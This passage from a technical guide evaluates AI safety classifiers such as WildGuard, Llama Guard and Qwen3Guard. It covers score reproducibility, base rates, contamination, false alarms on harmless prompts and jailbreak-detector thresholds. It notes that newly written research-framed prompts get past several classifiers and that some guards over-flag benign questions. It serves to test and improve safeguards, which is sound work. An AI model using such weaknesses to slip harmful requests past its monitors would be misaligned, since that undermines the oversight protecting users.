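new odds = old odds × (π′/(1 − π′)) / (π/(1 − π))

Here π is the share of unsafe messages in the test data and π′ is the share in real traffic. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If half of the test messages are unsafe but only 1% of real messages are, the corrected odds are about 0.04 to 1, or a probability of about 4%.

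Rare harm also changes which model to choose. Hu compares models by their expected cost per message:

cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With 5% harmful messages (π) and λ at 1, OLMo has the lowest weighted error of Hu's general-purpose models, at 0.12, but a system that never flagged anything would score 0.05. Flagging nothing also does better than OLMo in all five combinations of π and λ for which Hu's chart puts OLMo first. At 1% harmful messages and λ at 10, a classifier that catches half of the harm has to keep its false positive rate below about 5% to be better than flagging nothing. OLMo's rate is nearly 10% at its default threshold, so an operator would have to raise the threshold before using it.

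## Comparing published scores with independent re-runs

A re-run is a new measurement of a released classifier by someone other than its developer. Several re-runs of WildGuard have produced conflicting results. Two outside papers reported F1 scores within half a point of the developers' on nine of the ten tests they shared. A third paper reported a score 11 points lower on WildGuard's own test prompts, and Mozilla.ai, the company behind the any-guardrail library, reported one almost 7 points higher on a dataset with nearly the same name.

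### The scores side by side

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a classifier for text and images and tested many older ones for comparison. Mozilla.ai publishes scores for the classifiers its library supports. The table compares both sets of scores with the developers' own figures for judging prompts. All scores are F1 out of 100.

| Classifier and test | Developer | Yu and colleagues | Mozilla.ai |
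|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 77.7 | 95.6 |
| WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation set | 72.1 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, WildGuardTest | 88.5 | – | 96.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, OpenAI's moderation set | 67.9 | – | 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma, WildGuardTest | – | 68.1 | 80.2 |
| ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation set | about 82 | 78.7 | 76.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardTest | – | 80.6 | 83.0 |
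| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation set | – | 86.5 | 84.1 |

Google's figure of about 82 is calculated from ShieldGemma's ToxicChat score and its published average lead over WildGuard. Test conditions differ greatly between the columns.

| Measured by | Model | Metric | Data | Prompt and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | WildGuard 7B | F1 on the unsafe class | Whole test sets | WildGuard's own format and verdict |
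| Qwen Team | Qwen3Guard 4B, before final label cleaning | F1 | Public test sets | Built-in template, "controversial" counted as unsafe |
| Google | ShieldGemma 9B | F1 | OpenAI's moderation set | OpenAI's categories, best threshold on the test set |
| Yu and colleagues | WildGuard 7B, ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 8B | Called F1, but probably an average over both classes | Public test sets | Not described in the main text |
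| Mozilla.ai | WildGuard 7B, other sizes unstated | F1 | Samples, revision "unspecified" | The library's template, the classifier's own verdict (0.5 by default for ShieldGemma) |

Mozilla.ai's page on Llama Guard covers the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 but doesn't specify which one produced the scores. The licence it lists for the default model belongs to the smaller version, so the scores more likely came from that one. Mozilla.ai's ShieldGemma page covers three sizes, and the user has to supply a policy. The page gives neither the size nor the policy behind its scores, so nobody could repeat the test from the page alone.

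### Where WildGuard's scores hold up

*RealGuard* (2026), a paper on another new classifier, lists WildGuard's F1 on five sets of chatbot responses. *Safety Reconstructed* covers three of the same sets.

| Responses from | Rao and colleagues | *RealGuard* | *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.3 | 86.0 | – |
| BeaverTails | 84.4 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| XSTest | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
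| WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 75.6 | – |
| SafeRLHF | 64.2 | 64.1 | 92.4 |

RealGuard's figures differ slightly from the published ones, so they were not simply copied. *Safety Reconstructed* also reports WildGuard scores of 70.6 on ToxicChat and 72.6 on OpenAI's moderation set, compared with 70.8 and 72.1 in the WildGuard paper. Such close agreement between separate teams is good evidence that Rao and colleagues reported their results accurately and that others can run the model properly.

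The exception is SafeRLHF, where the same classifier scores 64 in two papers and 92 in the third. *Safety Reconstructed* may have used a different selection of SafeRLHF responses or a different rule for labelling them. This is more likely than a fault in running the model, which would probably have affected the paper's other scores too. Scores reported under the same dataset name may therefore come from different tests.

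### A baseline that looks wrong

Yu and colleagues report surprisingly high scores on ToxicChat. The first Llama Guard gets 94.5, compared with 61.6 in the WildGuard paper. This is probably because Yu and colleagues use weighted F1, which averages the F1 of the safe and unsafe classes in proportion to their size. About 93% of ToxicChat's messages are safe, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have a weighted F1 of about 89.

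The other results are also consistent with Yu and colleagues having used weighted F1. Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 75.8 for Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation set. If its recall was between 70% and 80%, its weighted F1 would be 84 to 86, which matches the 85.1 that Yu and colleagues report. On sets that contain only harmful prompts, weighted and ordinary F1 are equal, so scores from the two papers can be compared directly.

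| Harmful prompts only | Rao and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, SimpleSafetyTests | 93.0 | 92.5 |
| Llama Guard 2, SimpleSafetyTests | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| WildGuard, SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama Guard, HarmBench | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| Llama Guard 2, HarmBench | 94.0 | 92.6 |
| WildGuard, HarmBench | 98.9 | 92.0 |

The two Llama Guard models score about the same in both papers, but WildGuard's recall on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests, falls from 99% to 83%. Neither the formula nor the choice of data can explain the drop, since the other models were unaffected. Something specific to WildGuard's run, such as its template, parser or checkpoint, is a much better explanation.

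In the paper's comparison, WildGuard has the lowest average of all the models on text prompts. It scores 77.7 on WildGuardTest, behind the new 7-billion-parameter ProGuard at 85.9, but WildGuard's published score of 88.9 would put it ahead.

### Mozilla.ai's 0.956

Mozilla.ai's page on WildGuard gives an F1 of 0.955932 on "wildguardmix", with a warning that the data is contaminated. That name refers to the whole collection, which contains both WildGuard's training data and WildGuardTest. The page doesn't specify the revision, so a reader can't tell which part Mozilla.ai used.

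The scores have six decimal places, which is enough to estimate how many prompts were in the test. OR-Bench is the easiest place to start because Mozilla.ai reports a false positive rate for it, which is the number of wrongly flagged prompts divided by the number of harmless prompts.

| Classifier | False positive rate on OR-Bench | Matching fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.126316 | 36/285 |
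| WildGuard | 0.789474 | 225/285 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.814035 | 232/285 |
| PolyGuard | 0.733333 | 209/285 |
| GLiGuard | 0.680702 | 194/285 |

The rate on Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard* page is 232/285, which can't be reduced, so it fits a sample of 285 but not one of 95. The first two rates fit either size, since they also equal 12/95 and 75/95. The rates on the *PolyGuard* and *GLiGuard* pages fit 285 as well. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts, so Mozilla.ai tested on a small sample of it. On XSTest, the rates fit the full set of 250 safe prompts.

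The same method works on F1, which equals 2TP / (2TP + misses + false alarms). WildGuard's 0.955932 is 282/295, or 141 harmful prompts caught and 13 errors. Llama Guard's 0.83004 is 210/253, or 105 caught and 43 errors. The sample must therefore contain at least 141 harmful prompts, because WildGuard caught that many, and at most 148, because Llama Guard caught 105 and can't have missed more than 43. WildGuardTest has about 810. The true counts could be multiples of these, but it would be a strange coincidence for every classifier's fraction to reduce so neatly.

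#### Why the scores are higher

On OpenAI's moderation set, a different share of unsafe messages could explain the entire gap. The same arithmetic gives between 128 and 142 unsafe texts in Mozilla.ai's sample. If the sample had about 285 items, as on OR-Bench, nearly half were unsafe, compared with 31% of the full set. A classifier with a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.23 would have an F1 of 0.72 on the full set and 0.82 on an evenly balanced one, close to WildGuard's two scores of 0.721 and 0.816. Qwen3Guard's score rises by a similar amount.

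Mozilla.ai's F1 score on WildGuardMix is 6.7 points higher than the one WildGuard published. Balancing the sample explains little of this difference, because 46% of WildGuardTest's prompts are already harmful. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. At the published F1, a balanced sample of 285 prompts would produce about 32 errors, and the 95% margin on the score would be about 4 points either way. Mozilla.ai's score implies only 13 errors.

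The obvious explanation is contamination, but Qwen3Guard has no contamination warning on this dataset and scores even higher, at 0.969. That is about eight points above the Qwen Team's own figure for the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3Guard may still have been trained on WildGuardMix without Mozilla.ai knowing. Alternatively, the sample may have come from the training split and be easier for all classifiers. The training labels reflect how the prompts were generated and, for many items, GPT-4's checks. Human annotators who often disagreed labelled the test prompts, which limits how well any classifier can match them.

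Running WildGuard through Mozilla.ai's library on all 1,756 WildGuardTest prompts would resolve most of the uncertainty about the gap between the two scores. A score near 0.889 would mean that the library runs the model correctly and the sample caused the gap. Until someone does that, the 0.956 score neither confirms the published score nor gives a reason to doubt it.

The missing revision also matters for OR-Bench, because its difficulty depends on which prompts a tester draws. WildGuard wrongly flagged 225 of 285 harmless prompts from OR-Bench but only 3 of 250 from XSTest, although both sets are supposed to measure oversensitivity. An operator comparing these two rates needs to know exactly which prompts were used.

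### Llama Guard's score on ToxicChat

Meta reported an AUPRC of 0.626 for the first Llama Guard on ToxicChat, one of the field's most quoted zero-shot results. In *Replicating AUPRC of 0.624 in ToxiChat* (the title misstates the score), a thread on the model's Hugging Face page, the user jaimebellver asked how to reproduce the result, including what prompt and thresholds to use, how to prepare the data and how to extract the probabilities. Two other users replied that they had the same problem. Nobody from Meta answered, and the thread contains no procedure for reproducing the score.

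Two of the four questions have easy answers. The tester doesn't have to choose a threshold, because AUPRC covers all of them. The poster had calculated the score by dividing the model's probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". Meta uses the probability of "unsafe" directly, but the two scores rank messages almost identically as long as the model gives little probability to other tokens.

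The prompt is harder to reproduce. Inan and colleagues state that Llama Guard had the target dataset's taxonomy in its prompt. But ToxicChat's labels follow a definition of toxicity rather than a list of harm categories like OpenAI's, so someone repeating the test has to decide what to write in the prompt's policy slot. The choice of data could matter just as much. Scoring only the human-labelled items instead of the whole test half nearly doubles the share of toxic messages, which alone can change AUPRC by several points.

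Later papers have mostly copied the number or measured something else:

- Elesedy and colleagues list 0.63, taken from Meta's paper.
- Rao and colleagues ran the model and report an F1 of 61.6, which can't be converted to AUPRC.
- *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) measured AUPRC, but with Llama Guard's default instructions, so it ran a different test from Meta's.
- Choi and colleagues found a recall of 74.0% at a 5% false positive rate.

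The last result corresponds to an AUPRC of roughly 0.79, assuming that safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the test used only the human-labelled items. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so this doesn't show that Meta's figure is wrong, but it suggests that a careful re-run could come out well above 0.626.

Published scores for OpenAI's moderation service on ToxicChat differ even more. Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.254 using the service's own flags, whereas Elesedy and colleagues report 0.61. The second score comes with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.70, which is consistent with a much lower threshold. Both scores may be correct, but only the first reflects what a customer gets by using the service's flags unchanged.

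Elesedy and colleagues ran Llama Guard themselves on OpenAI's moderation set and got an AUPRC of 0.82, where Meta reported 0.847. Some items in that set lack labels for some categories, and they counted any such item as harmful. This difference in label mapping is large enough that a gap of 0.027 is unsurprising.

### Who is more likely to be wrong

Developers benefit from high scores and control the settings. The WildGuard results have held up well, but the paper's headline claim about refusals shows how presentation can make a result look stronger. Rao and colleagues report that WildGuard is up to 26.4% better than existing open tools at detecting refusals. This is a relative figure based on F1 scores of 88.6 and 70.1, a difference of 18.5 points. Several of the competing models had never been trained to detect refusals, so the team had to infer a refusal whenever such a model called the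 response safe. They also report a fairer comparison on harmful prompts only, where the lead over the best open model is about 4 points. They tried several prompts for GPT-4 and kept the best one, which favours a competitor.

People who build a new classifier may not look for faults that lower a rival's score, because those faults make their own result look better. Yu and colleagues' WildGuard scores look like an honest mistake of this kind. Sometimes the problem is the design of the comparison. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen models, and when it tests them on chatbot responses, it sends each model only the response, as if a user had written it. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't match normal use. It puts any model trained to read a response together with the user's message at a disadvantage.

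*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* labels its four baselines "Guard A" to "Guard D" in its results table, so readers can't identify them or compare their scores with those the developers reported.

Independent testers have less to gain from any particular result, but they usually know each model less well than its developer does. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested Llama Guard on 210 chatbot responses that Perspective had scored above 0.9 on at least one measure of toxicity. Llama Guard classified only 49 as unsafe with its default policy and 68 with a policy based on Perspective's definitions. The researchers read the responses, found Llama Guard's classifications questionable, and wrote to its developers to check their own setup. The default policy doesn't prohibit insults and profanity in general, which could account for many of the 161 responses classified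 as safe in the first run. This explains the second run less well, because its policy was supposed to cover insults and profanity.

Harsh and colleagues report a similarly odd result. Qwen3Guard caught all 103 of their HarmBench prompts but only 84 of their 154 StrongREJECT prompts, while the next four classifiers in their ranking caught all 154. Harsh and colleagues attribute this to dataset-specific biases. That may be right, but since the other four classifiers missed none of these prompts, a tester should read the 70 that Qwen3Guard missed, along with its raw outputs, before accepting that explanation.

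An error in a developer's test of its own classifier is likely to raise the score, while an uncorrected error by a rival using that classifier as a baseline is likely to lower it. Errors in independent re-runs can raise or lower the score. A score that two unrelated teams both obtain deserves more trust than a single result from the developer, a rival or an independent tester.

### Shared benchmarks and registries

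Mozilla.ai has built a registry to stop people from ranking scores that aren't comparable. According to its *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they have the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and test software. The registry groups scores by these fields and never compares scores from different groups. For example, it would separate scores on ToxicChat's two releases, and F1 at a fixed threshold from F1 at the best one. It also records whether Mozilla.ai measured each score or took it from a publication.

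The rule is good, but it depends on people filling in the fields. The pages for WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and the other classifiers above list every revision as "unspecified", and two unspecified revisions count as equal even if the data differed. The contamination warnings are also incomplete. WildGuard has none for Aegis, although its training data included related prompts.

The registry also can't show whether a published score has been reproduced. It records the test software for a published score as something like "published:model-card", which will never match the software Mozilla.ai uses, and scores can't be compared in the registry unless their software matches. This rule is sensible for a ranking, but checking a published score requires comparing it with a score from different software and explaining the difference.

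*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) runs every model through one pipeline. It combines 40 safety datasets, including new prompt sets in German, French, Italian and Spanish, and comes with a Python library that automates the test. In these tests, a general-purpose model could compete with dedicated classifiers of similar size. A common pipeline removes many accidental differences between runs, but a wrong template for one model would still affect all of that model's scores.

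IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models took the top places on a public leaderboard that followed, with the best models from Nvidia and Meta at 82, 80, 78 and 76%. An IBM researcher was pleased that IBM's models did well on "benchmarks we hadn't tested them on". But a classifier can be trained on a dataset without being tested on it, and with 40 public datasets, some overlap with its training data is quite likely.

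The leaderboard's average also favours multilingual models, because four of its six columns are prompts in other languages. Llama Guard 3 8B ranks above MD-Judge overall (78.3 to 74.3), but MD-Judge scores higher in English on both prompts (86.1 to 82.5) and responses (85.9 to 77.4). The overall ranking would mislead an operator with only English-speaking users. The same leaderboard gives Llama Guard 3 1B an F1 of 78.0 on English prompts, 4.5 points below the 8B version, so it matters which of the two Mozilla.ai ran.

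#### Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA

Artificial Analysis made its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which had several of its own classifiers in the test, but says it did the analysis independently. It publishes the model scores in charts, so readers have to read each one off a bar to compare it with other results. The main score is an equally weighted average of F1 on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest.

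The partnership between NVIDIA and Artificial Analysis is a reason to look at the setup. NVIDIA's classifiers ran with NVIDIA's own templates, while ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard depended on policies that Artificial Analysis wrote. This difference follows from how those three models work and needn't reflect favouritism, but poor wording could have lowered their scores more than NVIDIA's. A fair check would be to run them again with policies written by their developers.

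The study's ToxicChat scores will also differ from those in the WildGuard paper because Artificial Analysis used 5,083 messages, while Rao and colleagues used only the 2,853 that people had labelled. The extra messages can add false alarms but no correct detections, so including them can lower F1 but not raise it. The WildGuardTest runs also differ in size, with 1,699 prompts in one and 1,756 in the other.

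### Tracing a gap

When a re-run's score differs from the published one, the tester should change one setting at a time. It makes sense to start with changes that need only the saved outputs, since these take minutes.

1. Write the two setups side by side, with the exact model, data, label mapping, metric, threshold, prompt and software. A setting that the developer didn't document stays on the list of suspects.
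2. Recalculate the score with other formulas: F1 on the unsafe class, macro F1 and weighted F1. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, the same test gives a macro F1 of 0.866 and an unsafe-class F1 of 0.852. Two separate programs that both computed the unsafe-class score got 0.852 and 0.853.
3. Apply the other threshold, and the other rules for third labels and unreadable outputs.
4. Compare item counts and the share of unsafe messages. If possible, score only the items the developer used. Otherwise, use recall and the false positive rate to recalculate F1 for the developer's mix.
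5. Run the classifier again with a different template, and then separately with a different policy text, response slot, checkpoint and numerical precision. Go back to the original settings after each change.
6. Combine all the changes that made a difference and see how much of the gap remains.

Here is an invented case in which the published F1 on ToxicChat is 0.80 and the re-run gives 0.66.

| Change to the re-run | F1 |
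|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| Human-labelled items only | 0.73 |
| "Controversial" counted as safe | 0.70 |
| The developer's template | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.79 |

The template did not cause the difference in scores. The choice of items is the largest cause, followed by the third label. Their separate gains add up to 11 points, but together they give 13 because the effect of one depends on the other, which is why the last step is needed. If the combined score had reached only 0.72, the tester would have to keep looking for other causes or ask the developer for the raw outputs.

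A tester who gets those outputs can skip much of this. Reading fifty messages on which the two runs disagree is often enough to find the cause. The messages may all be long, for example, or the chatbot may have refused them all.

### When a score counts as reproduced

Two runs of the same weights on the same messages should give almost identical scores. Confidence intervals based on sampling are unsuitable for judging whether the scores agree, because both runs use the same sample. On a set with 78 unsafe responses, an interval might be wide enough to include the score from a run with a seriously faulty template.

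A margin of 1 F1 point is strict but achievable, given that nine of the ten outside measurements of WildGuard came within half a point. A score can reasonably be called reproduced if:

- someone outside the developer's organisation ran the same checkpoint on the same items, with the same label mapping, metric and threshold rule
- F1 is within 1 point of the published figure
- recall and the false positive rate, where the developer published them, are each within 2 points, since two different sets of errors can produce the same F1

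Reasoning models that sample their answers need several runs, with the average compared instead.

If the tester has only a different sample from the same dataset, the result can be consistent with the published score, which is a weaker finding than reproducing it. At an F1 near 0.89 on balanced data, the sampling error is about ±4 points for 285 messages, and reducing it to ±1 point would take roughly 4,000.

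By this standard, WildGuard's F1 on BeaverTails responses looks reproduced, with scores of 84.4, 84.1 and 84.1, provided the teams used the same items and labels. Mozilla.ai's results for WildGuard don't test the published scores closely enough to confirm or contradict them. No one can tell whether Llama Guard's 0.626 on ToxicChat meets the standard until Meta, or someone with its original files, says which messages and policy text produced it.

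## Judging what a score says about robustness

A reproducible score can still be weak evidence that a classifier is robust. Developers use "robust" for at least six different claims, each of which needs its own test.

| What "robust" can mean | A test that supports it | Results that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Stable on new items from a known source | Held-out items, with near copies kept on the same side of the split | A random split that scatters near copies across both sides |
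| Stable on new sources | Several whole datasets absent from training, scored separately | A held-out split, or an average over familiar datasets |
| Stable under other policies | Policies absent from training, some of which require opposite verdicts on the same message | Scores from one broad policy |
| Stable on newly written prompts | New prompts that match the old ones in kind, difficulty and share unsafe | New prompts that differ in all three |
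| Few false alarms on harmless prompts that look harmful | False positive rates on several such sets | F1, or the rate on a single set |
| Effective against someone who adapts to the classifier | Attackers who know the classifier and respond to its verdicts | Any fixed list of attacks |

### New items, sources and policies

New items from a known source are the easiest of these tests to pass, and the test is also easy to get wrong. Many collections contain several versions of one parent prompt, and a random split can put some versions in training and others in the test. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks, measures how much this matters by running cross-validation twice on 12,111 items from 16 public benchmarks. One run splits the items individually. The other keeps all versions of a parent prompt together, along with any texts whose Jaccard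 similarity is above about 0.8:

J(A, B) = (pieces of text found in both A and B) / (pieces found in either)

If two prompts contain 20 different pieces between them and share 16, their Jaccard similarity, J, is 0.8. The gap between the two cross-validation scores shows how much the near copies raised the score.

The same evaluation includes a paraphrase check, which tests whether verdicts stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Developers should report the result together with recall, because a classifier that labels everything safe would pass.

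The leave-one-dataset-out test is the most thorough way to check robustness to new sources, and in Fomin's study it lowered AUROC by 8 to 16.5 points. Testing on a few outside datasets takes less work. Akinrele and Gowda used three, including an injection test with harmless lookalikes and a standard injection test without them. A detector that reacts mainly to suspicious wording could do well on the standard test and badly on the one with lookalikes, and an average of the three scores would not show the difference.

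A benchmark can include many policies and still not show whether a classifier adapts to each one. *GuardSet-X* (2025) has over 150 policies from eight domains and more than 100,000 items. But many messages get the same verdict under different policies, so a classifier that always applies the same definition of harm could score well on average and still fail under an unusual policy. Results for each policy are more useful than the average, and so are results on items for which two policies require opposite verdicts.

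Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks should test how well classifiers follow a policy supplied at run time. In its own comparison, it gave each classifier that needed a policy a single broad one for all three datasets, so those scores don't measure how well the classifier would follow a different policy.

### Young's newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares classifiers on public and newly written prompts. The public set has 1,300 prompts, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks shared online and ordinary questions. Young created another 145, many of which place a request in a business or research setting. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89.

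All nine classifiers were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young takes these drops as a sign that the classifiers had overfitted to public benchmarks or even been trained on the test prompts. Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or Llama Guard 3 1B may be better choices than Qwen3Guard where operators expect new kinds of attack.

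However, the two sets contain very different shares of harmful prompts. Going by Young's totals, the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new one has 135 and 10. A classifier that labelled everything safe would have an accuracy of 38.5% on the public set (500/1,300) and 6.9% on the new one (10/145). Its accuracy would fall by 32 points even though its behaviour hadn't changed. If it labelled everything unsafe instead, its accuracy would rise by 32 points.

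#### Harmful prompts alone

Comparing recall removes this problem. Young doesn't give recall separately for the two sets, but it can be worked out from the published percentages. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the steps are:

1. It caught 21.8% of all 935 harmful prompts, or 204.
2. Its accuracy of 24.8% on the new set means 36 correct verdicts out of 145.
3. If it allowed all 10 harmless new prompts, the other 26 correct verdicts were harmful prompts that it caught. Its recall on new prompts was therefore 26/135, or 19.3%.
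4. The remaining 178 harmful prompts that it caught were public ones, so its recall there was 178/800, or 22.3%.

The reported 26-point drop in accuracy becomes a 3-point drop in recall. Step 3 is a reasonable assumption, since this classifier allowed 97.3% of harmless prompts overall. If it had flagged all ten, its recall would have been higher on the new prompts than on the public ones.

Qwen3Guard caught 767 harmful prompts in total and gave 49 correct verdicts on the new set. Assuming it classified all ten harmless prompts in the new set correctly, its recall was 91.0% (728/800) on public prompts and 28.9% (39/135) on new ones, a drop of 62 points. Even if it wrongly flagged all ten, the drop would be 53 points.

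The table repeats the calculation for all nine classifiers. WildGuard's recall is approximate because its published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts.

| Classifier | Reported drop in accuracy, in points | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts | Drop in recall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 50.6% | 45.9% | 4.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 | 59.4% | 47.4% | 12.0 |
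| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 22.3% | 19.3% | 3.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27.8 | 33.5% | 24.4% | 9.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 | 82.9% | 43.0% | 39.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 38.6 | 48.8% | 22.2% | 26.5 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 40.6 | 49.3% | 18.5% | 30.7 |
| WildGuard | 45.6 | about 85% | about 37% | about 48 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 | 91.0% | 28.9% | 62.1 |

Each recall in that column is based on only 135 new harmful prompts, so its margin of error is about 7 to 8 points. The drops for Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B could therefore be due to chance. The three classifiers with the highest recall on public prompts lost 40 points or more, far too much to be due to chance.

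A small drop in recall isn't a good reason to choose a classifier. Llama Guard 3 8B has the smallest drop, but it missed more than three-quarters of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard caught a larger share of the new harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3 8B caught of the public ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's stable recall is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the model gave no readable verdict on more than a third of harmful prompts, and a formatting fault could lower recall by a similar amount on both sets.

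Counting false alarms also makes Young's recommendation look doubtful. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B caught 62 and 64 of the 135 new harmful prompts, but each allowed only about 65% of harmless prompts. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B caught 58 and allowed 88% of the harmless ones. It would probably be the better choice for an operator who expects unfamiliar attacks, even though its recall fell by 40 points.

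#### Possible causes of the drop

The large drops are real, but contamination is only one possible cause, because the new prompts are also a different type from most of the public ones. Averaged over all the classifiers in Young's study, the error rate is 9 to 28% on the plain requests in JailbreakBench, about 55% on the two public collections of jailbreaks, and 77% on the new research-framed prompts. Classifiers got the jailbreaks wrong at least twice as often as the plain requests, although the jailbreaks had been public for years. So the type of prompt greatly affects the error rate, even for prompts developers could have trained on.

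Young also counts as harmful some prompts that might not break the classifiers' policies. In one, a customer asks for a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family. A shop may want its chatbot to refuse, but none of Qwen3Guard's nine categories covers late refunds. The study's boundary cases, which also count as harmful, include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. The high kappa shows that the labellers agreed with each other, but they may have followed a different policy from the classifiers'.

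Policy differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop for Qwen3Guard. It caught 39 of the 135 new prompts. To match its 91% recall on public prompts, only about 43 of the new ones could be harmful under its policy, so the labels on the other 92 or so would have to conflict with that policy. Young withheld the detailed prompts to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't count the actual conflicts.

Young acknowledges choosing attack styles that seemed likely to succeed, and says the gap could come from a change in the type of data, overfitting to certain prompt styles, or real differences in ability.

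A better test of contamination would pair each public prompt with a new one that makes a similar request just as directly and has the same label under the classifier's policy. It would also include some classifiers released before the public dataset. If contamination is the cause, classifiers released after the dataset should do worse on the new prompts than on the public ones, while the earlier classifiers should do about equally well on both.

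### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Mozilla.ai's pages on WildGuard, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard give false positive rates on the harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench.

| Classifier | Safe XSTest prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless OR-Bench prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 78.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 12.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 10.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 12.8% | 81.4% |

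WildGuard has the lowest false-alarm rate on XSTest and the second-highest on OR-Bench. Its lead over Llama Guard on XSTest, 3 false alarms against 7 out of 250, could be chance. On OR-Bench, WildGuard's rate is about six times as high.

The two sets test for different weaknesses. *XSTest* (2023), the paper behind the first set, attributes chatbots' refusals of its safe prompts to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the chatbots are too sensitive to certain words and phrases. WildGuard's score is good evidence that the classifier doesn't have this problem with the kinds of wording in XSTest.

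Mozilla.ai probably drew its 285 prompts from OR-Bench's especially difficult subset. The evidence is in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, where Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran two of the same classifiers on 100 prompts of each type.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts blocked | Hard OR-Bench prompts blocked | Ordinary OR-Bench prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81 | 10 | 1 |

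Mozilla.ai's rates of 78.9% and 12.6% are close to the results on the hard prompts and far from those on the ordinary ones. *OR-Bench* (2024) limits the hard subset to prompts that at least three large chatbots had refused, and warns that this exaggerates false refusals compared with normal use. It also warns that some prompts may be toxic or debatable, because a language model screened them. Selecting refused prompts makes these screening mistakes more common in the subset, since chatbots are more likely to refuse prompts that really are harmful. Some of the 78 WildGuard flags counted as false alarms may therefore be correct.

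Which classifier is better depends on what users ask. On ordinary OR-Bench prompts, WildGuard's block rate is 87 points higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, compared with 80 points for Llama Guard. On the hard prompts, the gap is 22 points for WildGuard and 71 for Llama Guard. An operator whose users often ask legitimate questions about dangerous subjects, such as a company that trains security staff, should give more weight to the results on hard prompts.

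### Setting the threshold on real traffic

Even with the right test prompts, an operator can get a misleading result by setting the threshold on the wrong messages. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this for jailbreak detectors that read a chatbot's internal signals, such as its hidden states. The study tested four such detectors on four chatbots with prompts from twelve families of jailbreak. Each threshold came from a set of harmless messages:

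threshold = the score that a share α of the harmless messages exceeds

Here α is the false alarm budget. With a budget of 5% and 200 harmless messages, the threshold lies just below the ten highest scores.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to ToxicChat's real user prompts. For a detector called MTK, which compares a message with a bank of harmless and malicious examples, the false alarm rate rose from the intended 5% to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chatbot. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chatbot, including those with a simple text-based detector that the team added for comparison. Using more Dolly prompts probably wouldn't have helped, because thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK lower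 false alarm rates.

For detectors that use a linear probe, setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks.

| Chatbot | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
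| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A developer who reported the Llama 2 probe's detection rate at the Dolly threshold alongside the 5% budget would be reporting two figures that an operator couldn't get together on this traffic.

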